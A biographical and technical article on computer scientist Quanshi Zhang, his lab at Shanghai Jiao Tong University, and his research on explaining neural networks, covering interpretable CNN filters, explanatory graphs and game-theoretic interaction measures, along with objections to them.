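# Quanshi Zhang (张拳石): career and research on explaining neural networks

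## Education, appointments and research group

Quanshi Zhang (张拳石) is a computer scientist and associate professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where he leads the Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning. He works on interpretability, which aims to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs in terms a person can check. His research began in computer vision, with methods for finding objects and their parts in images. In Shanghai his work became more mathematical. He studies whether one can split a network's output into a small number of effects, each belonging to a specific set of inputs, and use those effects to explain why some networks perform well on new data and others do not.

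### Neural networks and how people explain them

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and passes a number on to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them gradually over many examples until the outputs are close to the correct answers. A network with many layers is called a deep neural network (DNN) and can have millions of weights or far more. Reading them reveals almost nothing about why the network labelled one photograph a cat and another a dog.

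Many networks for images are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are built mainly from units called filters. Ideally, a filter responds to one kind of pattern wherever it appears in an image. Its responses form a grid, the feature map, with high values where the pattern occurs. Filters in the lower layers mostly respond to textures, while those in the higher layers more often respond to parts of objects. But a filter can also respond to more than one kind of pattern. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a filter in an ordinary network that responds to both the head and the leg of a cat, which makes it hard to say what the filter represents.

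Masking is a common way to probe a network. The researcher divides the input into variables, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image, replaces one with a neutral baseline value and checks how the output changes. If the score for "cat" drops sharply when a grey patch covers the ears, the ears mattered to that score.

Explanations are useful partly because accuracy can be misleading. A network overfits when it learns patterns that fit the training data but fail on new data. Testing it on new examples usually reveals this, but not if they contain the same accidental patterns as the training set. Zhang and colleagues mention a network that used the eyes in a photograph of a face to decide whether the person was wearing lipstick. Such a network can score well as long as lipstick and a certain appearance of the eyes occur together in the photographs.

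Researchers can explain a neural network in two ways. The first is to study a finished network from outside, by masking or other means, without changing its weights. This works on networks that people already use, but there is no known correct explanation to check the results against, and the methods disagree. In *Efforts in Pushing XAI Towards Science*, his slides for a 2020 tutorial ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), Zhang compared six explanation methods on one image to show that their results conflict. The second way is to change the training so that the network is easier to interpret. Zhang and colleagues did this by pushing each filter in a high layer towards a single object part. Such a network needs its own training run, and their article on the method acknowledges that the constraint may slightly reduce accuracy. Zhang has worked in both ways, though most of his later papers explain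 finished networks.

### Education and appointments

Zhang received a bachelor's degree in machine intelligence from Peking University in 2009, then a master's degree in 2011 and a doctorate in 2014 from the University of Tokyo. The author note in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* confirms these dates and places the Tokyo degrees in the university's centre for spatial information science. Ryosuke Shibasaki supervised his work at Tokyo, according to Zhang's biography *Quanshi Zhang*, which survives as a copy on a third party's site. The two sources differ only on the master's degree, which is an M.Eng. in the biography and an M.S. in the author note.

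Zhang and Shibasaki kept publishing together after 2014. Zhang's dblp bibliography lists a joint paper on how people move after natural disasters (2017) and another on finding shared patterns in visual data (2019). The 2017 paper is not closely related to neural networks, but it fits the wide range of interests on his John Hopcroft Center staff page, which lists robotics, data mining and 3D reconstruction alongside machine learning.

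In 2014 Zhang went to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) as a postdoctoral researcher under Song-Chun Zhu, a professor of statistics and computer science known for statistical models of vision. There Zhang began to focus on the internal workings of neural networks. Ying Nian Wu, a statistician at UCLA, regularly co-authored papers with Zhang and Zhu. The three worked on extracting object parts from trained CNNs and on training CNNs with filters that are easier to interpret. Zhang and Zhu also published a survey of visual interpretability in 2018.

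Zhang next joined the John Hopcroft Center for Computer Science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. According to the university's *2 Young SJTU Teachers Awarded in ACM TURC 2021* (2021), the Center opened in 2017 under the direction of John Hopcroft, the Turing Award winner. Zhang's biographies don't give the year he moved, but he was there by 16 January 2019, when his slide deck *Deep Visual Models with Interpretable Features and Modularized Structures* (2019) listed the Center under his name.

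His title has been associate professor in all available records. The Center's newsletter (John Hopcroft Center, 2021) lists him as a "tenure-track associate professor". The university's record of *RASAT* (2022), a paper he co-wrote on turning questions into database queries, lists him as an "associate professor" in the School of Electronic Information and Electrical Engineering, the Center's parent school. His current school is less certain. *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs* (Zhou, Ren and Zhang, 2025), a paper from his lab, lists both that school and the School of Computer Science as affiliations, so at least some of the group now belongs to the latter.

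### The laboratory

The group's stated aims have changed over time. The Center's staff page describes an early programme to train readable networks directly and to convert the contents of trained networks into a hierarchy of meaningful concepts. Zhang also expected that features a person can read would transfer better to new tasks and so help a network learn from little data.

By the 2020 tutorial, the research programme had become more theoretical. Zhang's slides distinguish "semantic" explanation, which covers the concepts a network uses for a prediction, from "mathematical" explanation, which covers how capable and reliable the network is. He illustrated the second with a car that has run safely for a year. Its makers cannot tell from that record whether it has an accident once a year or once in ten years, and they have no accidents to learn from when improving it. He judged much of the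 semantic work in the field to be "still heuristic technologies, rather than science".

The lab studies interactions, which are numerical effects that sets of input variables jointly have on a network's output. *Interpretability of Neural Networks Based on Game-theoretic Interactions* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents interactions as a link between what a network has encoded and how well it performs on new or adversarial inputs. This is an ambitious goal for one quantity, and most of the lab's papers since 2020 address part of it.

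Up to December 2025, dblp lists 23 journal articles, 60 conference papers and 81 informal items for Zhang. Most of the informal items are preprints of papers that also appear in the other two groups. The Lab for Interpretability and Theory-Driven Deep Learning has a public page with code for several of the papers, so outsiders can rerun at least part of the work. The page doesn't list the group's members, who are easier to identify from the papers' author lists and their own web pages.

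Huilin Zhou has been with the group for much of its existence. She graduated in mathematics from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in 2019 and then became a doctoral candidate in Shanghai. Her early work with Zhang built trees that show how a language network combines the words of a sentence. Her later papers used interactions to explain how well networks generalise to data they did not train on, and to draw lessons for human players from a network that plays the board game Go. She is first author of the 2024 overview and the 2025 paper on "first principles".

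Huiqi Deng came from applied mathematics. Deng's page records a doctorate from Sun Yat-sen University in 2021, followed by a postdoctoral fellowship under Zhang. During that time, Deng and colleagues studied a "representation bottleneck", a limit on which interactions networks readily learn. They also brought fourteen attribution methods, which score each input variable for its share in the output, under one mathematical description. Deng has since become an assistant professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, which gives the theory a second base outside Shanghai, led by one of its own developers. Deng's talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, was still about interactions, and Deng and Zhang were still posting joint papers in December 2025.

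According to the page *Mingjie Li*, Li earned a bachelor's degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2021, began a master's course under Zhang that September, and interned on recommender systems in 2023 at ByteDance, the owner of the video app Douyin. Li was already publishing with Zhang as an undergraduate. The papers examine how to define and measure interactions, and whether a network really encodes anything that can properly be called a symbolic concept, a question on which the whole programme depends. When the page was written, Li was looking for a job as a machine learning engineer starting in 2024.

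Qihan Ren and Siyu Lou appear in dblp as frequent co-authors of Zhang. Ren has published with him since 2020. Ren led the work on proving sparsity, the finding that only a few of the possible interactions have effects large enough to matter, and co-authored a later study of how interactions appear and disappear during training. Another of Ren's papers argues that Bayesian neural networks, which give each weight a range of possible values instead of a single one, avoid encoding complex and fragile concepts. Lou has published with Zhang since 2023. Their joint papers include HarsanyiNet, a network design that computes exact Shapley values (a game-theory method for dividing credit fairly among players, here the input variables) in a single pass, and a search for interactions that different networks share. As first author, Lou then tried to separate memorisation from reasoning in large language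 models.

### Collaborators and funding

Zhang's longest collaboration has been with researchers from UCLA. Zhu is not listed on the joint papers after 2021, but Wu was still a co-author in 2025, at the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on artificial intelligence. In Shanghai, Zhang worked with Liyao Xiang, whom the John Hopcroft Center lists among its AI faculty, on networks that hide private information in the data they process. Liang Lin has co-written several of the recent papers on training and overfitting. Zhang has also worked outside this field, publishing a method with six others in 2022 for recognising whole-brain activity in a freely moving roundworm.

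Microsoft Research Asia was an early industrial partner. A first-person note on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, *神经网络的可解释性,从经验主义到数学建模* ("Interpretability of neural networks, from empiricism to mathematical modelling"), describes "Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP" as joint work with that laboratory. Chaoyu Guan, Xiting Wang, Zhang and three others presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2019. It measured how much information about each word in a sentence a language network discards at each layer, using a scale that allows comparison across layers and networks. According to Zhang's summary in the tutorial, BERT and the Transformer, two designs from the family behind today's language models, usually dropped meaningless words in the first third of their layers, while an older design, the LSTM, failed to pick out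 the important words at all.

Unlike the many methods that colour in the important words of one sentence, this paper compares different networks. The coloured pictures depend on each method's own scale, and Zhang argues in his slides that this prevents a fair comparison even between two layers of the same network.

Zhang's research has had both Chinese and American funding. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, with authors in Shanghai and Los Angeles, acknowledges support from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and the explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the American defence research agency. The more recent projects listed on his Shanghai Jiao Tong University faculty page are Chinese. They include theoretical proofs that symbolic explanations of networks are rigorous, a project on "large-model risk management", a framework agreement with Huawei on multimedia technology,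 and a prototype system for evaluating the interpretability of large models, with China Telecom's Shanghai branch. The page gives the projects' titles but not their results.

### Awards and service

Zhang won the ACM China Rising Star Award for 2020. The Chinese council of the Association for Computing Machinery gives the award to two young scholars in China each year for their research potential, rather than for a particular result. The other winner that year was Xin Wang of Tsinghua University, according to ACM China's *Award Introduction*. The pandemic delayed the ceremony, and Zhang received the award at a conference held in Hefei from 30 July to 1 August 2021.

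Zhang also edited the proceedings of a workshop on network interpretability at AAAI in 2019, with Lixin Fan and Bolei Zhou. In 2021 he was first editor of the proceedings of an ICML workshop on the theory, criticism and applications of explainable AI. The 2020 slides are from a tutorial on the trustworthiness of interpretable machine learning at IJCAI, another of the main conferences on artificial intelligence.

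Zhang has also spoken to wider audiences. In July 2021 he joined a panel on "AI for good" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai with Qi Yuan, then chief AI scientist of the financial technology company Ant Group. According to the Center's newsletter, Zhang said that a model must first be truthful, and only then can people judge by human values whether it is good. The following month he spoke at the Future Forum, a Chinese science charity, on how the public, lawmakers and developers mean different things when they ask for explainable AI.

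## Finding object parts in images: the Tokyo and UCLA work

Zhang's early research was about learning what an object looks like from photographs in which nobody had marked its parts. In Tokyo he converted the images into graphs. At UCLA he looked for object parts inside convolutional networks, and later changed how such networks were trained so that each filter would respond to one part. The experiments, which date from 2014 to about 2020, used the image networks of that period, mostly on photographs of animals.

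### Recurring patterns in cluttered images

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2014), in *Attributed Graph Mining and Matching*, turned an image into a graph by tracing the outlines in it and cutting them into straight segments. Each segment became a node, with numbers describing the small image patches at its two ends. An edge between each pair of nodes recorded how the segments were positioned relative to each other, such as the angle between them. With a depth camera, the graph could also record lengths and positions in three dimensions.

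A basket in a cluttered room then corresponds to a small piece of a large graph, and a similar piece should appear in the graph of any other photograph of a basket. The aim is to find the largest recurring piece. Existing data-mining methods for this relied on exact labels for nodes and edges. Photographs have no such labels and no two baskets match exactly, so Zhang and his co-authors defined a "soft attributed pattern", which allows limited variation.

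The algorithm takes in a rough starting template, the graphs of the training images, a threshold for the permitted variation and a maximum number of rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Match every node of the template to a node in each image, or to "none" if the part is hidden, keeping the total mismatch as small as possible.
2. Replace the template's numbers with the averages over the matched nodes and edges.
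3. Find the node with the worst average mismatch and delete it if the mismatch exceeds the threshold.
4. Search the images for a node that the template lacks and add it if its mismatch is within the threshold.

Adding a node is the hardest step. The node's numbers are averages over its matches in the images, but finding the matches seems to require the numbers. Zhang and colleagues avoided this circular problem by measuring mismatch with squared differences. The total squared distance of several values from their average depends only on the distances between the values. The algorithm can therefore choose one candidate node in each image so that the candidates are as similar as possible, and then calculate the averages.

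The resulting graph model of the object can locate objects of the same kind in new images. Zhang's group tested it on seven kinds of everyday object, including baskets, dustpans and bicycles. In every category, their method had the highest matching rate of the eight compared, both with and without depth data. From colour images alone, the rate ranged from 72.9% for notebook computers to 99.0% for dustpans. With depth data, it was at least 93.6%. A competing method that could delete nodes but not add them reached 60.3% for notebook computers in colour images.

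*Object Discovery* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2016), a journal paper, presented the approach as the first attempt to mine the largest recurring subgraphs from messy visual data. The method is "unsupervised" only in the sense that nobody has to mark which nodes correspond. It still needs a template, which in the 2014 tests came from a labelled object in one image. *Visual Graph Mining* (Zhang, Song and Shibasaki, 2017) stated that earlier graph mining of this kind worked only for simple rigid objects, because it assumed that no two parts moved much relative to each other. The revised method learned which spatial relations to use. For an animal, it could use the position of the head relative to the body and ignore that of the forefeet relative to the hind feet.

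In Los Angeles, Zhang, Wu and Zhu replaced the flat pattern with a hierarchy called an And-Or graph (*Mining And-Or Graphs for Graph Matching and Object Discovery*, 2015). An AND node represents a whole made up of all its children, such as a head with eyes, ears and a nose. An OR node represents a choice between its children, such as a head seen from the front or from the side. These nodes are parts of an object model, whereas the AND and OR interactions in Zhang's later work are effects on a network's output.

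### Training each filter to respond to one part

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) tried to stop filters from mixing several patterns by changing how the network is trained. Training normally reduces a loss, a number that is large when the network classifies images wrongly. They also gave each filter in the high layers its own loss, which is large when the filter's responses do not look like those of a detector for a single part. The method needs no part labels.

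The filter loss compares each feature map with a set of templates. For a map of n by n cells, there are n² positive templates, one for each place where the part could be. A positive template is highest at that place, and its value at distance d from it is τ · max(1 − βd/n, −1), where τ and β are positive constants. With β set to 4, the values become negative beyond a quarter of the map's width, so responses beyond that distance reduce the match. There is also one negative template for images that do not contain the part. Its value is −τ in every cell, so a map with no responses fits it best.

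To measure the fit between a map x and a template t, one multiplies their values cell by cell and adds the products. The exponential of this sum, scaled so that the values for all training maps add up to one, gives the probability p(x|t). The filter loss is the negative mutual information between the maps X and the templates T:

Loss = −MI(X; T) = −Σ p(t) Σ p(x|t) log [p(x|t) / p(x)]

The outer sum runs over the templates and the inner sum over the maps. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is high when the location of the part largely determines where the filter responds. Zhang and colleagues proved that, apart from a constant, the loss is the sum of the uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category and the uncertainty about where in the image the part is. A filter that responds equally to cats and dogs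 increases the first, and one that responds to both the head and the leg of a cat increases the second.

For each training image, the network finds the cell where each filter in the interpretable layers responds most strongly. It uses the template centred there as a mask, which removes responses elsewhere. Training then updates the filter's weights using both losses. Each filter is assigned the category whose images activate it most. For images in that category, the filter loss favours a closer fit to the centred template, and for other images it favours a closer fit to the negative template. Nobody chooses in advance which part a filter will detect, and the part may have no ordinary name. For example, a filter might respond to the area where the torso meets the tail.

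In their longer 2019 article, Zhang and colleagues state that the method assumes each image contains only one target object and that different categories do not share parts. They also treat a shape that repeats across an object as texture rather than as a part.

The experiments covered 37 animal categories from three datasets of photographs with labelled parts: ILSVRC Animal-Part, CUB200-2011 (birds) and Pascal VOC Part. The networks were AlexNet and three versions of VGG, image classifiers from the first half of the 2010s. Zhang, Wu and Zhu left out residual networks, a newer design in which shortcuts carry features past some layers, because the shortcuts mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map.

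They used two measures of whether a filter tracks a part. For part interpretability, they projected the strongest 0.5% of a filter's responses onto the image and checked whether they overlapped sufficiently with a labelled part. The score is the share of images in which this happens for the best-matching part. Location instability measures the variation across images in the distance from a filter's strongest response to landmarks such as the head, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. Lower values are better. The table gives averages for networks that distinguished one animal category from other images in Pascal VOC Part, with the ordinary network before the arrow and the interpretable one after it.

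| Network | Part interpretability | Location instability | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.40 → 93.93 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.82 → 94.17 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.74 → 95.47 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.66 → 95.39 |

Across all three collections, the interpretable networks lost between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points of accuracy on this task. When a network had to tell several animals apart, accuracy rose. On the six Pascal categories, VGG-16 went from 89.7% to 91.6% and VGG-S from 78.2% to 86.1%. Zhang, Wu and Zhu suggested that filters with a clear meaning early in training make the rest of the learning easier. But the interpretable networks also had one more layer than the networks they were compared with, so the gain may not come from the filter loss alone.

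In the 2019 article, Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of the loss and the mask separately. For VGG-16 on Pascal VOC Part, adding an ordinary layer, with neither mask nor loss, reduced location instability from 0.139 to 0.125. It was 0.094 with the mask alone and 0.096 with both, so the mask accounts for almost all of the further improvement. The loss had a clearer effect on how concentrated the responses were before masking, raising the share near the peak from 37% to 57%. In another test, on the first interpretable layer only, they found that the loss did reduce location instability.

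Zhang's group also found that the interpretable networks were usually easier to fool with adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. The group attributed this to the filters' use of object parts rather than texture.

Both articles report that the interpretable networks usually picked out animals' heads, but when the group later labeled individual filters by hand, the labels were more varied. About 90% of the filters in the cat network responded to the eyes, the nose and mouth, or the ears, while 75% of those in the horse network responded to the torso.

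### Separating the patterns in a trained filter

*Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that takes a trained network and a set of object images without part labels, and returns a graph with several layers, each corresponding to a layer of the network. Each node represents one part pattern. An edge links patterns in neighbouring layers that occur together and keep a stable position relative to each other. One filter can have many nodes, so the graph can represent a horse's head and neck separately even when the same filter responds to both.

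The method treats a filter's feature map as a distribution of activity over the image and models that distribution as a mixture of patterns plus a noise component. It begins at the highest layer, where patterns cover large parts, and works down. A peak in a lower layer counts as a part pattern if it keeps a steady distance and direction from certain patterns in the layer above. Peaks that move independently are more likely to be background. The algorithm alternates between assigning activity to patterns and adjusting the patterns' positions and links.

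The researchers had to set the number of patterns for each filter in advance. For VGG-16, they chose 20 in the two upper layers of the graph and 40 in the two lower ones. The method therefore finds the patterns that best fit a filter's activity, but not how many the filter really has.

This study did include residual networks, with 50 and 152 layers, as well as VGG-16 and the encoder of an image-generating network called VAE-GAN. On bird images, location instability fell from 0.140 for the raw filters of VGG-16 to 0.064 for the graph's nodes, and from 0.133 to 0.085 for the 50-layer residual network. Each figure covers only the 500 highest-scoring patterns or filters. With three labelled heads per category, a model built from the nodes located bird heads with an average error of 0.086 of the object's diagonal, compared with 0.233 for the best competing method.

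*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, a longer account from 2018, keeps the same basic design. The graph's main advantage over the interpretable network is that it leaves the original classifier unchanged, so no accuracy is lost. Its disadvantage is that it is a second model, which Zhang and colleagues wrote covers the main part patterns rather than all the information in the network. By contrast, the filters of an interpretable network are the ones it uses to classify images.

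Zhang later tried to combine the two. His 2019 slides describe an "explainer" network that learns to reproduce the features of an unmodified "performer" network. Part of each feature passes through interpretable filters and the rest through ordinary ones, and training increases the interpretable share. The slides also list the conflict between interpretability and classification performance as a lesson of this work.

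### Learning parts by question and answer

The patterns inside a network are not labeled, so someone still has to say which of them belong to a "head" or a "neck". Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering*, tried to minimize this labeling. They built an And-Or graph on top of a trained VGG-16. The top node represents the named part and is an OR node, which chooses among templates for the part's different appearances. Each template is an AND node that combines smaller patterns. Each pattern is another OR node, which chooses among network units at slightly different positions.

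The program uses the current graph to look for the part in all the images. It then picks the image whose annotation should improve the graph most, and a person checks whether it has found the part correctly. The person can confirm the result, correct the location, correct both the template and the location, report a new appearance of the part, or say that the part is absent. For a correction or a new appearance, the person must also mark the part, and the program uses the mark to refine the graph or add a branch.

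According to Zhang and colleagues, the method needed about one-sixth to one-third as many part annotations as Fast R-CNN, a standard object detector, for similar or better results. For heads in Pascal VOC Part, its average error with ten annotations was 0.148, against 0.161 for the better version of Fast R-CNN with thirty. Across the thirty ILSVRC categories, its error was 0.113 with ten annotations and 0.097 with twenty, against 0.105 for Fast R-CNN with thirty. The annotation process involved more human effort than these counts suggest, since collecting twenty annotations for birds took 112 questions.

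### From parts to a decision

Knowing which part a filter responds to helps explain a network's mistakes. When an interpretable network mistook another image for its target animal, Zhang and colleagues could show which regions its filters had wrongly detected as parts. They also used a separate method to estimate how much each part contributed to a prediction.

A filter that responds to a dog's head shows where the network finds evidence, but not how it combines that evidence with the rest. In one network, the head alone might be enough for the answer "dog", while in another it might count only if a torso is also present. The filter's feature maps could look the same in both. The filter loss does not remove this ambiguity, because it applies only to the filters, and later layers can still combine their responses in any way that reduces classification errors. Scoring each part separately also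 does not show whether a part has its effect alone or only together with others. Zhang's later work on interactions deals with these joint effects directly.

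## Explaining an output by interactions between inputs

If a dog's head and torso together raise a neural network's score for "dog" by more than the sum of their separate contributions, the extra amount is the interaction between them. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players who work together can divide what they earn. Here the input variables are the players and the network's output is the payoff. In 1963, the economist John Harsanyi published a formula for the part of a payoff that a group earns together and no smaller group within it earns. Game theorists call this amount the Harsanyi dividend.

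### AND interactions

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, used the Harsanyi dividend to break down the outputs of neural networks. Let v(T) be the output when the variables in a set T keep their real values and baseline values replace all the others. For a classifier, v is usually the log odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to that answer. The AND interaction of a set S is then

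I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The subsets include S itself and the empty set. For a pair of variables, the formula reduces to v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither). For a larger set, it subtracts everything that the smaller sets within it already account for.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, illustrate the need for joint effects with the film review "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose that a network gives positive scores to favourable reviews, and that masking "never" and "fails" produces these invented outputs:

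| Words left visible | Output v | Effect I of exactly that set |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "never" | −1 | −1 |
| "fails" | −2 | −2 |
| both | 3 | 6 |

The joint effect is 3 − (−1) − (−2) + 0 = 6. Each word lowers the score when it appears without the other, but their joint effect raises it by more than the two decreases combined. The four effects add up to 0 − 1 − 2 + 6 = 3, the output for the complete phrase.

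Shapley values don't show this pattern because they divide each joint effect equally among the words involved. "Never" receives −1 + 3 = 2 and "fails" receives −2 + 3 = 1. These also add up to 3, but both words now seem positive. Kang and colleagues found that methods that score words individually gave both words positive scores in this sentence.

### OR interactions and the fitting step

Some words duplicate each other. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, give the example of a film that a reviewer calls "boring and disappointing", where either word is enough to make the review negative. They define the OR interaction of a non-empty set S as

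I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N \ T), summed over all subsets T of S

where N \ T means all the input variables except those in T. This is the AND formula with the roles of "masked" and "visible" exchanged.

Suppose the output is −2 if at least one of the two words is visible and 0 if neither is. Describing this with AND interactions alone takes three effects, −2 for each word and +2 for the pair, because the −2 would otherwise be counted twice when both words are visible. A single OR interaction of −2 describes the same output. If any one of ten words were enough, an explanation with AND interactions alone would need 1,023 effects, while one OR interaction would still be enough.

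A real network's output may contain both kinds, and the parts are not labelled. Li and Zhang therefore split the output for every masked input into an AND part, ½v(T) + p(T), and an OR part, ½v(T) − p(T). A computer then searches for the values of p that minimize the total size of all the effects, Σ|I_and(S)| + Σ|I_or(S)|. In the film example, the search would move the whole output into the OR part, because this reduces the total from 6 to 2.

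Minimising a sum of absolute values, as in the standard statistical technique called the lasso, tends to push small values to zero. Li and Zhang also let the sum of effects differ from each output by up to 5% of the gap between the outputs for the complete and the fully masked input, which removes more of the small effects.

### An identity and an empirical claim

For any set T of visible inputs, the AND effects of all subsets of T add up exactly to v(T). A table of 2ⁿ outputs can therefore be converted into a table of 2ⁿ effects and back. Because this is an algebraic identity, it holds for an untrained network or a list of random numbers as well as for a trained network.

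Some of the early evidence for the method only confirms the identity, which holds for every network. In 2021, Jie Ren and colleagues compared explanation methods by how closely their scores added up to the outputs for masked inputs. Their own method had practically zero error, as the identity guarantees, while the errors of the others were often in the hundreds or thousands.

Zhang's group makes the empirical claim that only a few of the effects are large, and calls these salient and the rest noise. Ten variables can give a thousand effects, and if these were all of similar size, the list would be as hard to understand as the network. A person can read the list if thirty effects are enough to reproduce the output.

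Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, addressed the concern that the effects are "just a mathematical transformation". They argued that real concepts should have three properties that the identity doesn't guarantee. A small number of concepts should be enough to explain an output, they should recur in other inputs and other networks, and each should consistently favour the same category. In their tests on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes, each input had about 20 to 80 salient effects, meaning those larger than 5% of the largest. They also described extreme cases in which a network failed to learn recurring patterns.

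Another check uses networks whose correct explanation is known. Jie Ren and colleagues trained two small networks to reproduce functions they had built from AND and OR patterns. They then measured the overlap between the patterns their method found and the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.97 for one network and 0.98 for the other, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the best competing measure. This is better evidence than the comparison of errors, although the networks were trained on exactly the kind of patterns the method looks for.

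### How many effects matter

The broadest test of sparsity is from August 2026. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, examined three kinds of network:

- Four image classifiers, VGG-16 and three residual networks, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet.
- Language models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-distilled and Phi-4 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, on 100 sentences about subjects such as trade and public health.
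- PointNet, which classifies objects from points in three-dimensional space, on 100 motorbikes.

They used ten input variables for each photograph or sentence and nine for each motorbike. For a photograph, they divided an early feature map into 25 blocks and took the ten with the strongest average response. For a sentence, they selected meaningful words or phrases by hand. For a motorbike, they used parts such as the seat and the front wheel, and masked a part by moving its points to the centre of the object.

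Ten variables allow 2,048 possible AND and OR effects, and nine allow 1,024. The average number of salient effects per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models. This average stayed fairly stable from the smallest models to the largest, so sparsity does not seem to depend on a network's size.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the 100 largest effects, added a constant to compensate for the missing ones, and predicted the network's output for every masked version of the input. The predictions had an R² of 0.997, where 1 means a perfect match. The identity alone doesn't guarantee this result, because it requires all the effects. If the outputs were random, 100 effects would not predict them this accurately.

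However, the 100 effects explain only how the output changes as the ten selected blocks of each photograph are shown or hidden. The other 15 blocks stayed visible throughout, and they also influence the network.

### Why the effects might be few

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, tried to prove that sparsity follows from the way people expect a good classifier to behave. Their proof has three conditions:

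1. No interaction involves more than M variables, where M is smaller than n.
2. The average output rises, or at least does not fall, as more variables become visible.
3. The average output does not collapse when variables disappear. With m′ variables visible, it must be at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m visible, for every m′ ≤ m and some positive constant p.

The second and third conditions concern averages over all masked inputs with the same number of visible variables, so revealing one more word can still lower the score.

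These averages limit the sum of all the effects of a given order. If the effects of one order are all positive and add up to 10, no more than 100 of them can be larger than 0.1. If many are negative, the sum can be small despite numerous large effects, so the proof also uses η, the share of the total that remains after positive and negative effects cancel. The limit on the number of effects larger than a threshold τ at each order grows roughly as n^(p+δ)/(τ|η|), where δ is a correction term. The number of possible sets grows much faster than this limit when n is large and p is small.

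Qihan Ren and colleagues checked the conditions on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences. The average output rose steadily for 84.52% to 89.87% of the sentences, and p was usually between 0.9 and 1.5. The models averaged about 29 to 51 salient effects per sentence, out of 1,024 possible. The calculated limits averaged 184 to 293, so they were correct but loose. Sentences that did not meet the second condition also had few salient effects, averaging between 43 and 80, so that condition is not necessary for sparsity.

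The 2023 paper also describes functions that are not sparse, such as one whose output depends on whether the number of visible variables is odd or even. Every variable then matters in every context, and no small set determines the output. Random noise in the output also creates many effects.

In the 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues dropped the limit on order and kept two conditions. The average output must rise as more of the input becomes visible, and it must do so smoothly. If v̄(k) is the average output with k variables visible, smoothness means that

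|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n

for a constant C. The left-hand side measures how much the gain from one more variable differs from the gain from the variable before it. Neither condition refers to the design of the network.

The upper limit on the number of salient effects is U = M/(ηε). M is defined differently here than in the 2023 proof. The effects of each order are summed, and the absolute values of these sums are added together. M is the smallest such total that still reproduces the average outputs. ε is both the permitted error and the size above which an effect counts as salient, and η is again the share of the effects that remains after cancellation. With the invented values M = 1, η = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, an input could have no more than 80 salient effects.

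Zhang and colleagues measured η but did not derive it. It averaged 0.376 for language models and 0.247 for image networks, and it was above 0.1 for 96.6% and 86.9% of the inputs respectively. If it were close to zero, the limit would be too high to be useful. Calculating η also requires the sizes of all the individual effects, and anyone who has those can count the large ones directly. The formula helps explain why sparsity is common, but it can't establish in advance that a new network will be sparse.

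### Objections to the masking and the fitting

The effects depend on how the input is masked. Replacing part of a photograph with a grey patch, an average colour or a blurred patch can give different outputs. Jie Ren and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that sparsity depends partly on the baseline values, which stand in for the masked variables, and they adjusted those values to make the effects sparser. They kept each baseline close to the variable's average over the data, which limits how much the adjustment can achieve. They also described choosing the best baseline as an open problem. The identity holds for any baseline, so it can't be used to choose one.

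The results also depend on how the variables are chosen. If a person treats "never fails" as one phrase, a single variable with an effect of 3 replaces the two words' joint effect of 6 in the explanation. Both descriptions are correct, but only the one with separate words shows that the network combined them. Automatic selection, such as taking the ten most active blocks of a photograph, removes the personal judgement but still leaves most of the picture out of the explanation.

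Another objection is that the fitting step is designed to find sparse effects, so finding them is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues reply that the objective encourages sparsity but does not guarantee it, because the effects must still reproduce the output for every masked input within the permitted error. This is a fair reply about the number of effects, but it does not show that the fitted effects are the right ones.

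Zhang's own group has published evidence that the interactions extracted from a network may depend on the starting values used in the fitting step. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran this step twice on the same BERT model and the same sentences, with different starting values. The 100 strongest interactions from each run overlapped by only 21%, though both sets accounted for the outputs and were about equally sparse.

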